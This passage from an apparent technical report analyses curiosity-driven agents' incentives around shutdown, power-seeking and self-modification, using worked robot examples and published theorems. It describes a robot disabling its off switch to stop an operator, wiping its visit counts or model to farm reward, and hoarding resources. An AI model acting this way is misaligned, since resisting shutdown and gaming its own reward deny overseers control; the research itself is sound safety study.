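The second plan is better when b > 1 − γ. Waiting one step reduces the value of the shutdown bonus by a tenth, so the visit must add more than that. On the 25th visit to a place, b is 0.2, so the first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth 1.1. On the 400th visit, b is 0.05, so the first plan is still worth 1 but the second is worth 0.95.

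Comparing two plans is enough because b never rises, so if one more visit isn't worth the delay now, no later visit will be either. The bonus falls to 0.1 on the 100th visit, so the robot shuts down after about 100 visits to each place, or 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, and the robot stays for about 10,000 visits to each place. In general the number of visits to each place is 1/(1 − γ)², which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In the limit itself, where Corollary 6.14 applies, both choices have a long-run average reward of zero, so the robot is indifferent.

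If the off state instead keeps giving its own count bonus (1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on), being off has a total value of 4.47, the same as standing in any other new place. The same comparison then gives a threshold of (1 − γ) × 4.47, or 0.4469. The bonus for a fifth visit is 0.4472, just above the threshold, so the robot leaves after five visits to each place.

| What being off pays | Anticipating planner, γ = 0.9 | Anticipating planner, γ = 0.99 | Snapshot planner |
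|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never leaves | Never leaves | Never leaves |
| 1, once | Leaves after about 100 visits to each place | About 10,000 | Leaves at the same point |
| Its own count bonus at every step | Leaves after 5 | 37 | Leaves by the end of the first tour |

In the last row, the snapshot planner values the off state at 10 because it assumes that state will pay 1 per step forever. After one tour, the best ordinary place pays 0.71 per step, which the planner values at 7.1 on the same false assumption that rewards stay fixed, so it switches itself off. It gets 4.5, while an anticipating planner in the same position would have continued and collected 6.5. In the middle row, the off state pays only once, so the snapshot planner does not overestimate it. It compares 1 with b/(1 − γ), which gives the same threshold as the correct calculation.

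With a fixed reward, the robot's preference about shutdown would not change. If every place always gave a reward of 0.2 and the off state gave a reward of 1 once, the value of staying on would always be 2. The curious robot's preference reverses with experience, even though its reward formula stays the same.

The stricter first-visit bonus makes the reversal abrupt. A robot that earns 1 for each new place, including the off state, visits the ten ordinary places and then switches itself off. It leaves the off state for last because it can't go anywhere else once it is off.

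#### Adding a task

Designers often add a curiosity bonus b to a task reward. If the task reward is r per step, the robot keeps running while r + b > 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the robot runs permanently if r is at least 0.1, because b is always positive. If r is lower, the bonus can delay shutdown but not prevent it.

#### Declining to switch off and resisting

A robot that would never switch itself off may still do little to stop someone else from doing it. If being off gives no reward, the tour is worth 8.8 to a new robot, about 1 after 100 visits to each place, and about 0.1 after 10,000. The robot would give up at most that much reward to avoid being switched off.

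Suppose an operator is about to switch the robot off, and the robot can disable the switch in one step at a penalty of 0.5. The robot disables the switch until it has made about 320 visits to each place, and after that it lets the operator switch it off. Its incentive to resist is therefore strongest when it is new, and fades even though no one designed it to.

### The sign of the reward

The stopping rule can also include a penalty c for every step the robot spends switched on. The robot then stays on while b − c > (1 − γ)D, where D is the one-off reward for shutting down. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step has the same effect as a shutdown reward of 1, so a robot with that penalty and no shutdown reward also shuts down after about 100 visits to each place.

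Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for a very wide class of worlds. Their agents are relatives of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every world a computer program could simulate and gives simpler worlds more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what unlimited intelligence would do. The probabilities AIXI assigns to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent has died and so observes nothing.

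They show that a reward-maximising agent with such beliefs behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and that gives zero reward at every step. Nobody has to program that zero into the agent, because futures in which it observes nothing contribute nothing to the sum of its expected rewards.

For an agent that knows how its world works, two results follow:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once.
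- If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

The proofs are short. A fatal action has a value of exactly 0. If rewards are non-negative, some other action has a value above 0, and if rewards are negative, every other action has a value below 0.

Shifting an agent's rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can change whether it avoids being shut down. This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices. Here the constant shifts every reward except the one for being dead, which stays at 0. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when the other rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best when they run from −1 to 0.

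The rewards in this model can depend on the agent's whole history, so the result about non-negative rewards also covers bonuses that change as the agent learns. Count bonuses, first-visit bonuses and squared prediction errors are never negative, so an agent that receives them avoids actions that are certain to kill it. Learning progress can be negative, so an agent that forgets faster than it learns has a reason to switch itself off if being off gives zero reward.

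How the bonus is normalized matters too. Dividing it by its spread, as Burda and colleagues do, doesn't change its sign. Subtracting the average, as Zhang and colleagues do within each group of answers, makes below-average bonuses negative. Language models answering mathematics questions have no off state to choose, but a designer who subtracted the average from a robot's bonus would change its incentive to avoid shutdown, perhaps without noticing.

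Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, before it could improve itself much further. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a hard design problem.

A milder version would subtract a penalty per step from the curiosity bonus, so that the robot retires when its world becomes dull. This fails if the robot can keep its world from becoming dull. The robot in the earlier example kept its average bonus at about 0.57 per step by wiping its visit counts after every third visit, so a penalty of 0.1 per step would never make it retire.

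### When there is nothing left to learn

Unlike the count bonus, information gain can reach zero. Suppose a robot is rewarded for information gain and receives zero reward while off. It prefers to stay on as long as it expects to learn something. Once it has no uncertainty left in its beliefs, every future, including shutdown, gives zero reward, so it is indifferent between staying on and being shut down. Martin and colleagues exclude this case from their theorems by assuming that some action always has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

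Small details can decide whether an indifferent robot switches off. Suppose the robot has only the flashing lamp to watch, with an unknown chance of red, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01 bits. If the flashes split evenly between the colours, information gain falls below the penalty after about 70 flashes and the robot switches off. If the reward is learning progress instead, it switches off after about 140. With no penalty, the choice depends on whatever breaks ties, such as the order in which the software lists the robot's actions.

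A snapshot planner rewarded for learning progress can also be indifferent to shutdown at the start, before its model has begun to improve. An anticipating planner expects the improvement and therefore avoids shutdown.

*AIXIjs* (2017) notes that an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about which world it is in would be satisfied only when no uncertainty remained. If the agent considers every possible world, it can never reach that point. However long it observes green emeralds, it can't rule out that they will turn blue at some later date.

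But an agent with lingering doubts can still expect very little reward from resolving them. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) study a reward-seeking agent that explores more often when it expects to gain more information. They prove that its probability of exploring goes to zero if its initial uncertainty is finite. An agent rewarded only for information gain would likewise become almost indifferent to being shut down, with a tiny remaining reason to avoid it.

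#### Curiosity about the switch

The robot may be curious about shutdown. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its off switch is a dummy. If it presses the switch and nothing happens, it learns one bit, but if the switch works, it turns off and learns nothing. Pressing the switch is therefore worth half a bit on average.

The robot presses to gain that half bit even before it has learned everything else. Delaying by one step lets it gain whatever else it can learn in that step, but postpones the half bit. Pressing becomes the better choice once the gain from everything else drops below about 0.09 bits per step, which for the lamp happens after about six flashes.

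The way a designer handles death in an agent's formula can also make the agent prefer it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives an example with an entropy-seeking agent, which prefers actions whose results are hard for it to predict. One action reveals which of two worlds the agent is in, but has a 90 per cent chance of ending the world, in which case the agent observes nothing. The other action reveals nothing and has a 50 per cent chance of ending the world. The agent's formula scores the informative action at 0.43 and the uninformative one at 0.5, because it treats the chance of ending as if it were something to learn.

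By the same formula, an action that was certain to keep the world going and had a predictable result would score 0, so the agent would rather let a coin toss decide whether it survives than take that action. The standard fix rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The informative action then scores 1 and the other 0, as they should. But the rescaled probabilities leave out the chance that the world ends, so the agent now picks the informative action despite its 90 per cent chance of ending the world.

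#### Survival as a means

Fatal actions usually end a curious agent's learning, which gives it a reason to survive. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare four idealised agents that can alter their own inputs through a device called a delusion box. The environment can also rewrite the agents' programs, which amounts to killing them.

An agent that maximises ordinary reward uses the box to give itself the maximum reward forever. After that, it only needs to prevent changes to its program, so under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is survival. A knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. It has to keep interacting with the real world, and it still tries to survive because it couldn't go on learning if its program were rewritten.

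Ring and Orseau argue that this does not make it a survival agent, because an agent must be alive to be surprised but staying alive does not guarantee surprise. They don't prove this, but the robot's tour supports it, since the robot has less reason to stay on as it runs out of new things to see. A pure survival agent's reason to stay on does not shrink in this way, and the agent may even stop exploring if it comes to suspect that one of its actions would damage its program.

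### A world that never runs out

If every step took the robot to a new place, it would stay on forever. Its next bonus would always be 1, which is above both thresholds (0.1 if the off state gives a bonus once, and 0.4469 if it keeps giving a count bonus). In the second case, a snapshot planner would be indifferent between shutting down and staying on at every step, because it would value both the off state and the endless supply of new places at 10.

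Real worlds are more likely to produce novelty at intervals. Take a robot with a first-visit bonus that has already been everywhere, so that familiar places pay nothing. A new place opens every k steps, and the off state pays 1 once. Just after visiting a new place, the robot can switch off for 1 or wait for the next. Waiting for ever is worth

γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^k),

which is 1.02 for k = 7 and 0.84 for k = 8. The robot stays if a new place opens at least every seven steps and leaves if the gap is longer. With γ = 0.99 it can tolerate a gap of up to 69 steps. A world can therefore supply unlimited novelty and still lose the robot, if the novelty comes too slowly for the robot's discount rate.

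Noise can reward an agent for surprise just as novelty does. The lamp that flashes red or green at random gives the robot 1 bit of surprisal per flash for as long as it watches. At γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 10, so the robot never switches itself off, although it stopped learning anything of note long ago. *AIXIjs* similarly describes entropy-seeking agents as getting "hooked on noise". Such an agent would resist shutdown just as much after ten thousand flashes as after ten, whereas an information-gain agent watching the same lamp would by then have almost no incentive to resist.

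### Exploring until something breaks

In all these cases the robot knows what the switch does, or at least the probability of each possible effect. An agent that has to learn how its world works may destroy itself by accident. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a certain kind of exploring agent will almost surely destroy itself unless it loses the ability to do so.

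Despite the title, the agents in the theorem maximise an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 that comes from the environment, not a reward for curiosity. They explore because they must meet a demanding guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. It requires that, in every world a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its situation at that time. An agent in a trap meets this standard easily, because nothing it could do would earn more.

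Cohen and colleagues assume that the world doesn't restart after a disaster and that the true world contains no "heaven", a situation in which the agent gets near-maximal reward forever from some point on. They prove that for any event, such as the agent's destruction, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible (Theorem 1).

An event stays accessible if the agent keeps finding itself in some recognisable kind of situation where following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If no such situation keeps coming up, the event has become inaccessible. An agent that can no longer even destroy itself has usually lost many other abilities too, and the paper calls it incapacitated. The paper compares this to a mental hospital that takes away pens.

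The proof depends on showing that the agent must try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only a finite number of times, although the situation that calls for it keeps coming up.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one so far, except that trying the plan once more would bring maximal reward for ever. A computer could simulate this world too, and the agent's experience can't tell the two apart.
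3. In the second world the agent keeps passing up maximal reward, so it doesn't approach the best achievable value there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable world.
4. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least an ε chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it for ever is zero.

Suppose an agent explores by walking along a ledge, with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal fall each time. Its chance of surviving 100 walks is 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004 per cent. Exploring less and less often isn't enough by itself to avoid an eventual fall. If the agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, that probability goes to zero, but the expected number of walks still grows without limit.

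A similar theorem holds under a weaker guarantee, which requires near-optimal performance only on average over time. In that version, an event that does not happen must become inaccessible at regular intervals.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

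#### Does the theorem cover curious agents?

The theorem does apply to some agents that use curiosity as a tool, such as BayesExp and Inq, two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss. Both explore to gain information and otherwise pursue reward. But the argument doesn't carry over to an agent rewarded only for information gain. The second step of the proof requires a world that gives maximum reward forever, which is impossible for an agent with a finite amount to learn.

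Such an agent also has a reason to avoid traps, because it would stop learning in one. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an information-gain agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps and doesn't treat noise as information. Similarly, the robot with the doubtful off switch avoids shutdown for as long as it has enough else to learn.

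The theorem also doesn't cover every reward-seeker. AIXI weighs the likely benefit of exploring against the reward it gives up, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other might start giving 1 at some unknown time or might never give anything. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should try the uncertain action early on, because even a single try at the first step is better than never trying. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth less than 0.46, compared with a certain 0.5 from the other action, so it never tries again. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given the consequences of continuing to explore. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human, and in the long run does at least as well as that mentor.

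An agent that weighs risks still has to estimate them, and its own survival distorts the estimate. Martin and colleagues prove that an AIXI-like agent in a dangerous world becomes steadily more confident that it is in a safe one. It can observe that it has survived but never that it has died, so every observation counts in favour of safety. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that a staircase is safe and a 50 per cent probability that each trip carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying it. If it survives 100 trips, it lowers the probability of danger to 27 per cent, and if it survives 500, to less than 1 per cent, even if the staircase is dangerous. The effect is limited to what the robot has tried. It learns nothing about a cliff it has always avoided, and it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.

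## Would a curious agent gather resources and keep its options open?

An extra option that an agent can ignore can't worsen the best result it can reach, because everything it could do before is still available. This holds for both fixed and changing rewards. But the gain may be zero, and Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue still applies. An agent will pursue territory, tools or energy only if they are worth more to it than what it must give up to get them, so what matters is how much a curious agent would give up. The robot calculations below are again original to this report.

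Even the weak claim assumes that the agent forecasts its rewards correctly. The snapshot planner switched itself off after one tour and earned 4.5. Without the option to switch off, it would have carried on, which was worth 6.5.

### How much is more territory worth?

Suppose the robot can step from any of k places to any other, has T steps to spend, and doesn't discount the future. By dividing its steps evenly among the places, it can earn a total count bonus of about 2√(kT), the limit worked out earlier. (The exact total is lower by up to about 1.46 per place.)

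The table gives exact totals for 10,000 steps. For comparison, the last column shows an agent whose reward in each place is fixed and was drawn at random between 0 and 1. That agent knows the rewards and stays in the best place, where it receives a reward of k/(k + 1) per step on average.

| Places | Total count bonus | Value of one more place | Gain from doubling the places | Gain from doubling, fixed reward |
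|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 81 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 618 | 29 | 40% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1,859 | 8.6 | 37% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 5,021 | 1.9 | 29% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.005% |

By the formula, doubling the territory multiplies the total by √2, a gain of 41 per cent. The true gain is smaller when the robot visits each place only a few times, and it disappears once the robot can visit a new place at every step.

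The number of steps the robot would give up for an extra place falls quickly as it gains more places. It would spend up to about 4,900 of its 10,000 steps in a corridor with no reward to get a second place, but only about 85 to get a 101st. A hundred visits to the 101st place give a total reward of 18.6, but they replace a hundred visits elsewhere that would have given about 0.1 each, so the gain is only 8.6.

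The fixed-reward agent soon has little to gain from access to more places. Once it has a hundred to choose from, the best of them is probably close to the maximum reward, and a hundred more hardly help. The count-bonus robot never finds a place good enough to stay in, so it keeps gaining from more room long after the agents in the power-seeking theorems would have little use for it.

The value of more territory also depends on how patient the agent is. At γ = 0.9, no amount of territory can be worth more than 10, and a room with ten places was already worth 8.8.

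#### Old options and new ones

A curious agent can come to place little value on keeping an old option open while still placing a high value on gaining a new one. At the start of its 10,000 steps, the robot with a hundred places would give up 8.6 in reward to stop someone locking one of them. With 100 steps left, after visiting every place 99 times, it would give up only 0.0005, because losing a place would mean replacing a visit worth 0.1 with one worth 0.0995. At that point it would still give up 8.6 to gain access to a place it had never seen.

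By contrast, an agent with a fixed reward tends to stay in the best place it has found and explore little else.

### What would a knowledge-seeker pay for?

An agent rewarded for information gain has less incentive to gather resources and keep its options open. Orseau and colleagues designed their knowledge-seeking agent, KL-KSA, to gather as much information about its unknown environment as possible. *AIXIjs* defines the agent's reward as the reduction in its uncertainty, so the reward is negative when the agent becomes less certain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such agents don't have to trade exploration off against anything else.

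Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent of this kind should plan. They define the curiosity value of an action as

q(h, a) = g(a | h) + E[v(h′)],

where h is the agent's history so far, g is the information it expects from the action itself, and v(h′) is the curiosity value of the situation it ends up in. Resources enter through the second term. Picking up a key may teach the agent nothing, but it can lead to a situation in which there is more to learn.

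The information an agent can expect to gain from an action equals the mutual information between the observation and the unknown facts, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Sun and colleagues prove that these gains add up in expectation along a plan, so the expected total can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty about those facts.

#### Three boxes and a key

Three boxes each hold a red or a green ball, with even odds, so the robot starts with three bits of uncertainty. It can open two of the boxes by hand, but the third needs a key that takes four steps to fetch.

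Without discounting, the robot can learn two bits without the key and three with it, so the key is worth one bit. A second key is worth nothing. If the robot knows that the third ball always matches the first, the first key is worth nothing either. Similarly, if each box takes one battery charge to open, the robot has no use for a fourth charge, whereas a count-bonus robot could always use another charge for another visit.

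With γ = 0.9, the robot opens the two easy boxes first and then fetches the key. This plan is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9⁶, or 2.43, while fetching the key first is worth only 1.78. Now suppose that someone will take the key away unless the robot fetches it immediately. The robot leaves the key, because the two easy boxes alone are worth 1.9, which is still more than 1.78. At γ = 0.99, fetching the key first is worth 2.85 and opening only the easy boxes is worth 1.99, so the robot fetches the key first.

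An agent that looked only one step ahead would never fetch the key. But in Sun and colleagues' algorithm, computation grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With four actions and two possible observations, a five-step plan already involves 8⁵, or 32,768, sequences. So a knowledge-seeker with limited computing power may overlook resources that an ideal one would want.

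#### When the bound fails

The bound is useful only if the initial uncertainty is finite. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be any number between 0 and 1. No finite number of tosses settles the exact value, and the total information grows without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tosses. The same mathematics applies to the robot's lamp, where 10,000 flashes yield about 6 bits and a million yield about 9.4. Time and energy never become quite worthless to the robot, but the 990,000 flashes after the first 10,000 are together worth less than three and a half boxes.

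Their other, more troubling example is an endless row of slot machines. Later machines have more possible outcomes, and so more information to gain, and the number of machines available rises extremely fast. The expected information then grows so quickly that even its discounted total is infinite. They conclude that the value makes sense only if there is a limit on the information in the environment or on how fast it grows. A knowledge-seeker in a world where the questions kept getting harder would never have enough equipment.

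In a world with a finite amount to learn, the agent may also stop caring about options it has never used. Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Once it can predict what an option would lead to, it has no reason to keep that option available.

A designer can also limit how much exploration competes with other work. BayesExp, an agent that mixes reward-seeking with information-seeking, starts exploring only when the value of the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* relies on the fact that the fraction of steps BayesExp spends exploring falls towards zero, even though the threshold also falls. Its curiosity-driven demand for instruments should decline in the same way.

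### A counter as a supply of new states

So far, a resource has been useful to the robot only because it let the robot reach other states. With a count bonus, collecting the resource can itself be rewarding. Suppose the robot's state includes a display of how many coins it holds. "In the hall with 12 coins" and "in the hall with 13 coins" are then different states with separate visit counts. A robot that stands in the hall and picks up a coin at every step enters a new state each time, so it earns a total bonus of 10,000 over 10,000 steps, compared with 199 for standing there without coins. If each coin takes ten steps to collect, the total is 5,021, the same as if the robot had a thousand places to visit.

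This looks like greed, but the robot hoards because spending a coin takes it back to a total it has already seen. If it could run up debts, totals of −1, −2 and −3 would be just as new as 1, 2 and 3, so sinking steadily into debt would be as rewarding as getting rich.

Adding a clock to the display makes every step lead to a new state, wherever the robot is, so every policy that keeps it running earns 1 per step. The robot then has no incentive to gain coins or territory, only to stay on.

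The designer can remove the incentive to hoard by basing the bonus only on visits to places, not on how many coins the agent holds. The agent then has a reason to earn coins only for what they can buy. Suppose a robot with 100 places to visit can pay 50 coins to open 100 more. Each coin takes ten steps to earn, and the robot collects no bonus during those steps. Its total bonus is about 2,480 if it buys access and 1,859 if it doesn't, so it earns the 50 coins but has no reason to earn a 51st.

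A person who writes the list of features can easily leave something out, but this is harder when a network learns the features. Pathak and colleagues' method keeps whatever helps to infer the agent's action. An increase in the coin total is good evidence that the agent picked up a coin, so the feature network would probably keep the total. The method's bonus should still fade, provided the forward model learns that picking up a coin adds one and can apply this to totals it has not seen. Information gain also fades, because after a few coins the robot can predict the effect of picking up the next one.

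An experiment in *AIXIjs* shows that the way an agent represents its environment can change how much it explores. Two versions of a knowledge-seeking agent, with the same information-gain reward, explored the same maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The maze contained one dispenser, a tile that hands out reward at random times. The first version assumed that there was exactly one dispenser and was uncertain only about its location, while the second treated every tile as a separate unknown. Over 50 runs of 200 steps each, the first version visited 77 per cent of the reachable tiles on average and the second nearly 99 per cent. Once the first version had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. The unvisited tiles were therefore a resource only for the second version.

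### Control over the agent's own learner

An agent's own memory can be its most valuable resource. The robot described earlier has a single place to stand and a button that wipes its visit counts. By pressing the button after every third visit, it earns a reward of about 0.57 per step, or 5,711 over 10,000 steps. Without the button, it would need about 1,400 places to earn as much.

The button also makes extra territory less valuable. A robot with 100 places can visit each once, press the button and start again, which earns 9,901 out of a possible 10,000. More territory could add at most 99. So a robot that controls its own memory has little reason to expand but a strong reason to protect the button.

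A learning-progress reward depends on how the designer treats forgetting. Suppose the model's error falls from 1 to 0.4 to 0.1, then the robot wipes the model and the error returns to 1. The robot can repeat this cycle indefinitely.

| Reward | Error falls from 1 to 0.4 | Error falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | Wipe raises error to 1 | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0 |
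| Clipped at zero | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Absolute value | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Like information gain, the signed reward gives the robot no reason to wipe its model, but under the other two rewards the robot can get more reward by forgetting.

The signed reward protects against this only if it includes the rise in error when the robot wipes its model. Many systems would compute learning progress by measuring the error just before and just after each training update. If the robot wipes its model between two updates, the rise is left out, and the signed reward behaves like the clipped one. To include it, the designer has to compare each new error with the last one recorded, not with a fresh measurement taken just before the update.

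Information gain has the same weakness when it is measured as the divergence between old and new beliefs, one of its two common forms. This divergence is never negative, so no observation can reduce the total. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that draws 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of its step-by-step gains rises steadily, while the distance between its current and initial beliefs goes up and down, so the two measures end up far apart. An agent rewarded with the divergence at each step could therefore collect it again after a wipe.

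Some bonuses don't even require a cycle. If the robot could freeze its counts, it would receive a count bonus of 1 at every step. A robot rewarded for prediction error could keep earning reward by freezing its model while the model was still bad. Freezing would earn no reward for learning progress or information gain, because both depend on change.

#### Can knowledge be faked?

In an interview (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*), Orseau argued that an agent can't fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, as it can with reward, because it learns nothing from information it planted itself. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

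The argument works for an agent that tampers with its inputs but not for one that tampers with its memory, since an agent that forgets what it planted can discover it again. The knowledge-seeker in Ring and Orseau's model avoids this problem because its utility depends on how many candidate worlds its history will have ruled out by some distant date. Erasing part of that history would bring some of those worlds back and lower its utility.

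*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general condition, that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent's goals only if the agent foresees the effects of the modification and judges the future by its current utility function. The anticipating planner with the reset button meets the first requirement but not the second, because it scores each future visit using the counts recorded at that time. The designer could instead have it score future visits by the actual number of times it will have been there, whatever happens to the record. Standing still would then be worth 4.5, as before, and pressing the button would only waste a step.

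#### When someone else edits the memory

Other parties can also alter an agent's memory, and the agent may not notice. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, describes an environment that repeatedly lets an agent's history grow for N steps, deletes the last half of what was added, and changes one observation. Each shortened history still matches what the agent would have done, so the agent can't tell that anything is missing, and the environment can keep making these edits for as long as the agent runs.

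An agent with a reliable clock could detect this trick, because the history would be too short. The agents differ when the environment forges histories of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents eventually settle into behaviour that the environment could compute, so it could keep fabricating convincing histories for them indefinitely. A knowledge-seeker's actions remain unpredictable, so the environment could make only finitely many such forgeries. Orseau and Ring don't prove this, and they note a gap in the argument. The environment might transform the agent's real history into a false one instead of predicting what the agent would have done.

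The two kinds of curious robot would respond differently to a risk of memory loss. Suppose the knowledge-seeking robot has opened its three boxes, which can be opened only once, and has a 10 per cent chance of losing its memory. It would give up as much as 0.3 bits for a backup copy. A robot with a count bonus would have no use for the backup. It would give up some reward to keep the fault unrepaired, because after each memory loss the rooms it had already visited would count as new.

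## Do the results carry over to agents trained on a changing reward?

The robots in the earlier sections knew their bonus formulas, and most of them planned for those formulas perfectly. A real agent is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that its behaviour earns more reward. The power-seeking theorems can still apply, because Turner and Tadepalli's version covers any procedure that turns a parameter into a choice, and training is such a procedure. The remaining questions are what the parameter is and whether changing it still changes the outcome. The robot calculations below are again original.

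### Training as the decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained policy. Training takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a policy, with some randomness. Running the policy produces a sequence of events. Each parameter therefore gives every set of outcomes a probability, and the counting theorem requires only these probabilities.

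Turner and Tadepalli's simplest trained agent chooses only its first move in Montezuma's Revenge, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. During training it mostly repeats the move with the highest estimated reward and sometimes tries one at random. After training it always chooses the move with the highest estimate. They prove that, in every orbit, at least four times as many reward assignments lead the agent to favour the other four moves over "down" as lead it to favour "down" over them. This result doesn't require perfect learning. If the agent tried moves purely at random, it would have a 52 per cent chance of trying all five within 10 trials and a 99 per cent chance within 30.

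Most rewards for moves can favor different behavior from most rewards for consequences. If an agent can survive only by climbing down a ladder, most rewards for its first moves lead it to die, while most rewards for later situations lead it to climb down.

Turner and Tadepalli therefore also look at what the agent sees after 1,000 steps. Far more different screens are possible if it has left the first room, since it can be in other places with other items. A procedure that could find and reach the highest-reward screen would leave the room under most reward functions. Real learning algorithms cannot search every screen, so what they do depends on how well they explore. Swapping the values of the key and the sword can get an algorithm that explores several rooms to leave the first one. The swap doesn't have this effect on DQN, which never receives a reward from outside the first room. Go-Explore,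 a much stronger explorer that remembers how to return to places it has found, can probably be led to many more combinations of items.

Turner and Tadepalli argue cautiously about the algorithm that explores several rooms. The combinations they list include a sword and a key together, which is worth more than a key alone whenever swords have a positive value. Such an algorithm might leave the room under every assignment of positive values.

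A harder test gives a reward of 1 for the opening screen and 0 for everything else. Any reasonable algorithm learns to stand still. If the designer moves the reward to the final screen, an algorithm that explores poorly learns nothing, while a strong enough one learns to win the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that some algorithms are more impressive partly because designers can retarget them in this way. They expect that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

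### What an exploration bonus adds

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe Montezuma's Revenge as a game in which an agent needs an intrinsic reward during training to score consistently. An intrinsic reward can therefore make training more retargetable through the task reward without becoming the agent's goal.

Suppose a robot starts in the first of four rooms. Each room holds one item, and the items have values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The robot can keep only one item, and after training it fetches the most valuable one it knows about. If training discovers only the first room, the robot stays there under all 24 orders. If training discovers two rooms, the robot leaves under 12 orders, with three rooms under 16, and with all four under 18. Suppose plain training finds only the first room, while training with a count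 bonus finds all four. Even if the designer then removes the bonus, it has raised the number of orders under which the robot leaves from 0 to 18.

The proof still works here even though the reward changes. The theorist permutes the item values, which stay fixed as the robot learns. The bonus changes, but it is part of the process that turns those values into a policy, and the theorem applies to any such process that the permutations can redirect.

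The bonus does have to lead training to the outcomes that the task distinguishes. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark, while play runs a colourful display and reveals nothing about the alarm. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the paper's version of the count bonus chooses play. If a task later rewarded knowing about the alarm, an agent that had followed such a policy would not know whether it would ring. But the result covers only optimal policies. A learner may try both modes many times before it settles on one, so its training can contain evidence that its final policy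 would never collect.

### Bonuses that fade

Designers usually want the bonus gone by the end of training, because a bonus that persists can bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task. For this reason, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings.

A bonus can fade because the agent becomes familiar with the world, or because the designer turns it down on a schedule. Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), a method Forbes and colleagues tested, multiplies the bonus by a number that starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0 before training ends. *ICPO* (2025) compares four schedules for a bonus used to train language models, and recommends gradually raising the bonus's weight and then letting it decay.

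These two kinds of fading affect the robot's incentive to explore new rooms differently. With a count bonus, a room it has visited 10,000 times gives a bonus of 0.01, but a room it has never entered still offers 1. A schedule reduces the bonus for both rooms.

If the bonus is at most b per step, it can add at most b/(1 − γ) to the value of any plan. With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.1. If every wrong action loses the robot more than 0.1 in task reward, the bonus can't make a wrong action the better choice. But when two options give the same task reward, even a tiny bonus can decide between them. Suppose the robot has finished its work, and neither running nor being off gives any more task reward. If being off earns no bonus, a bonus of a millionth per step for running is enough to keep the robot running. When the schedule reduces the bonus to exactly zero, the robot is indifferent again,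 and habits left over from training may decide what it does.

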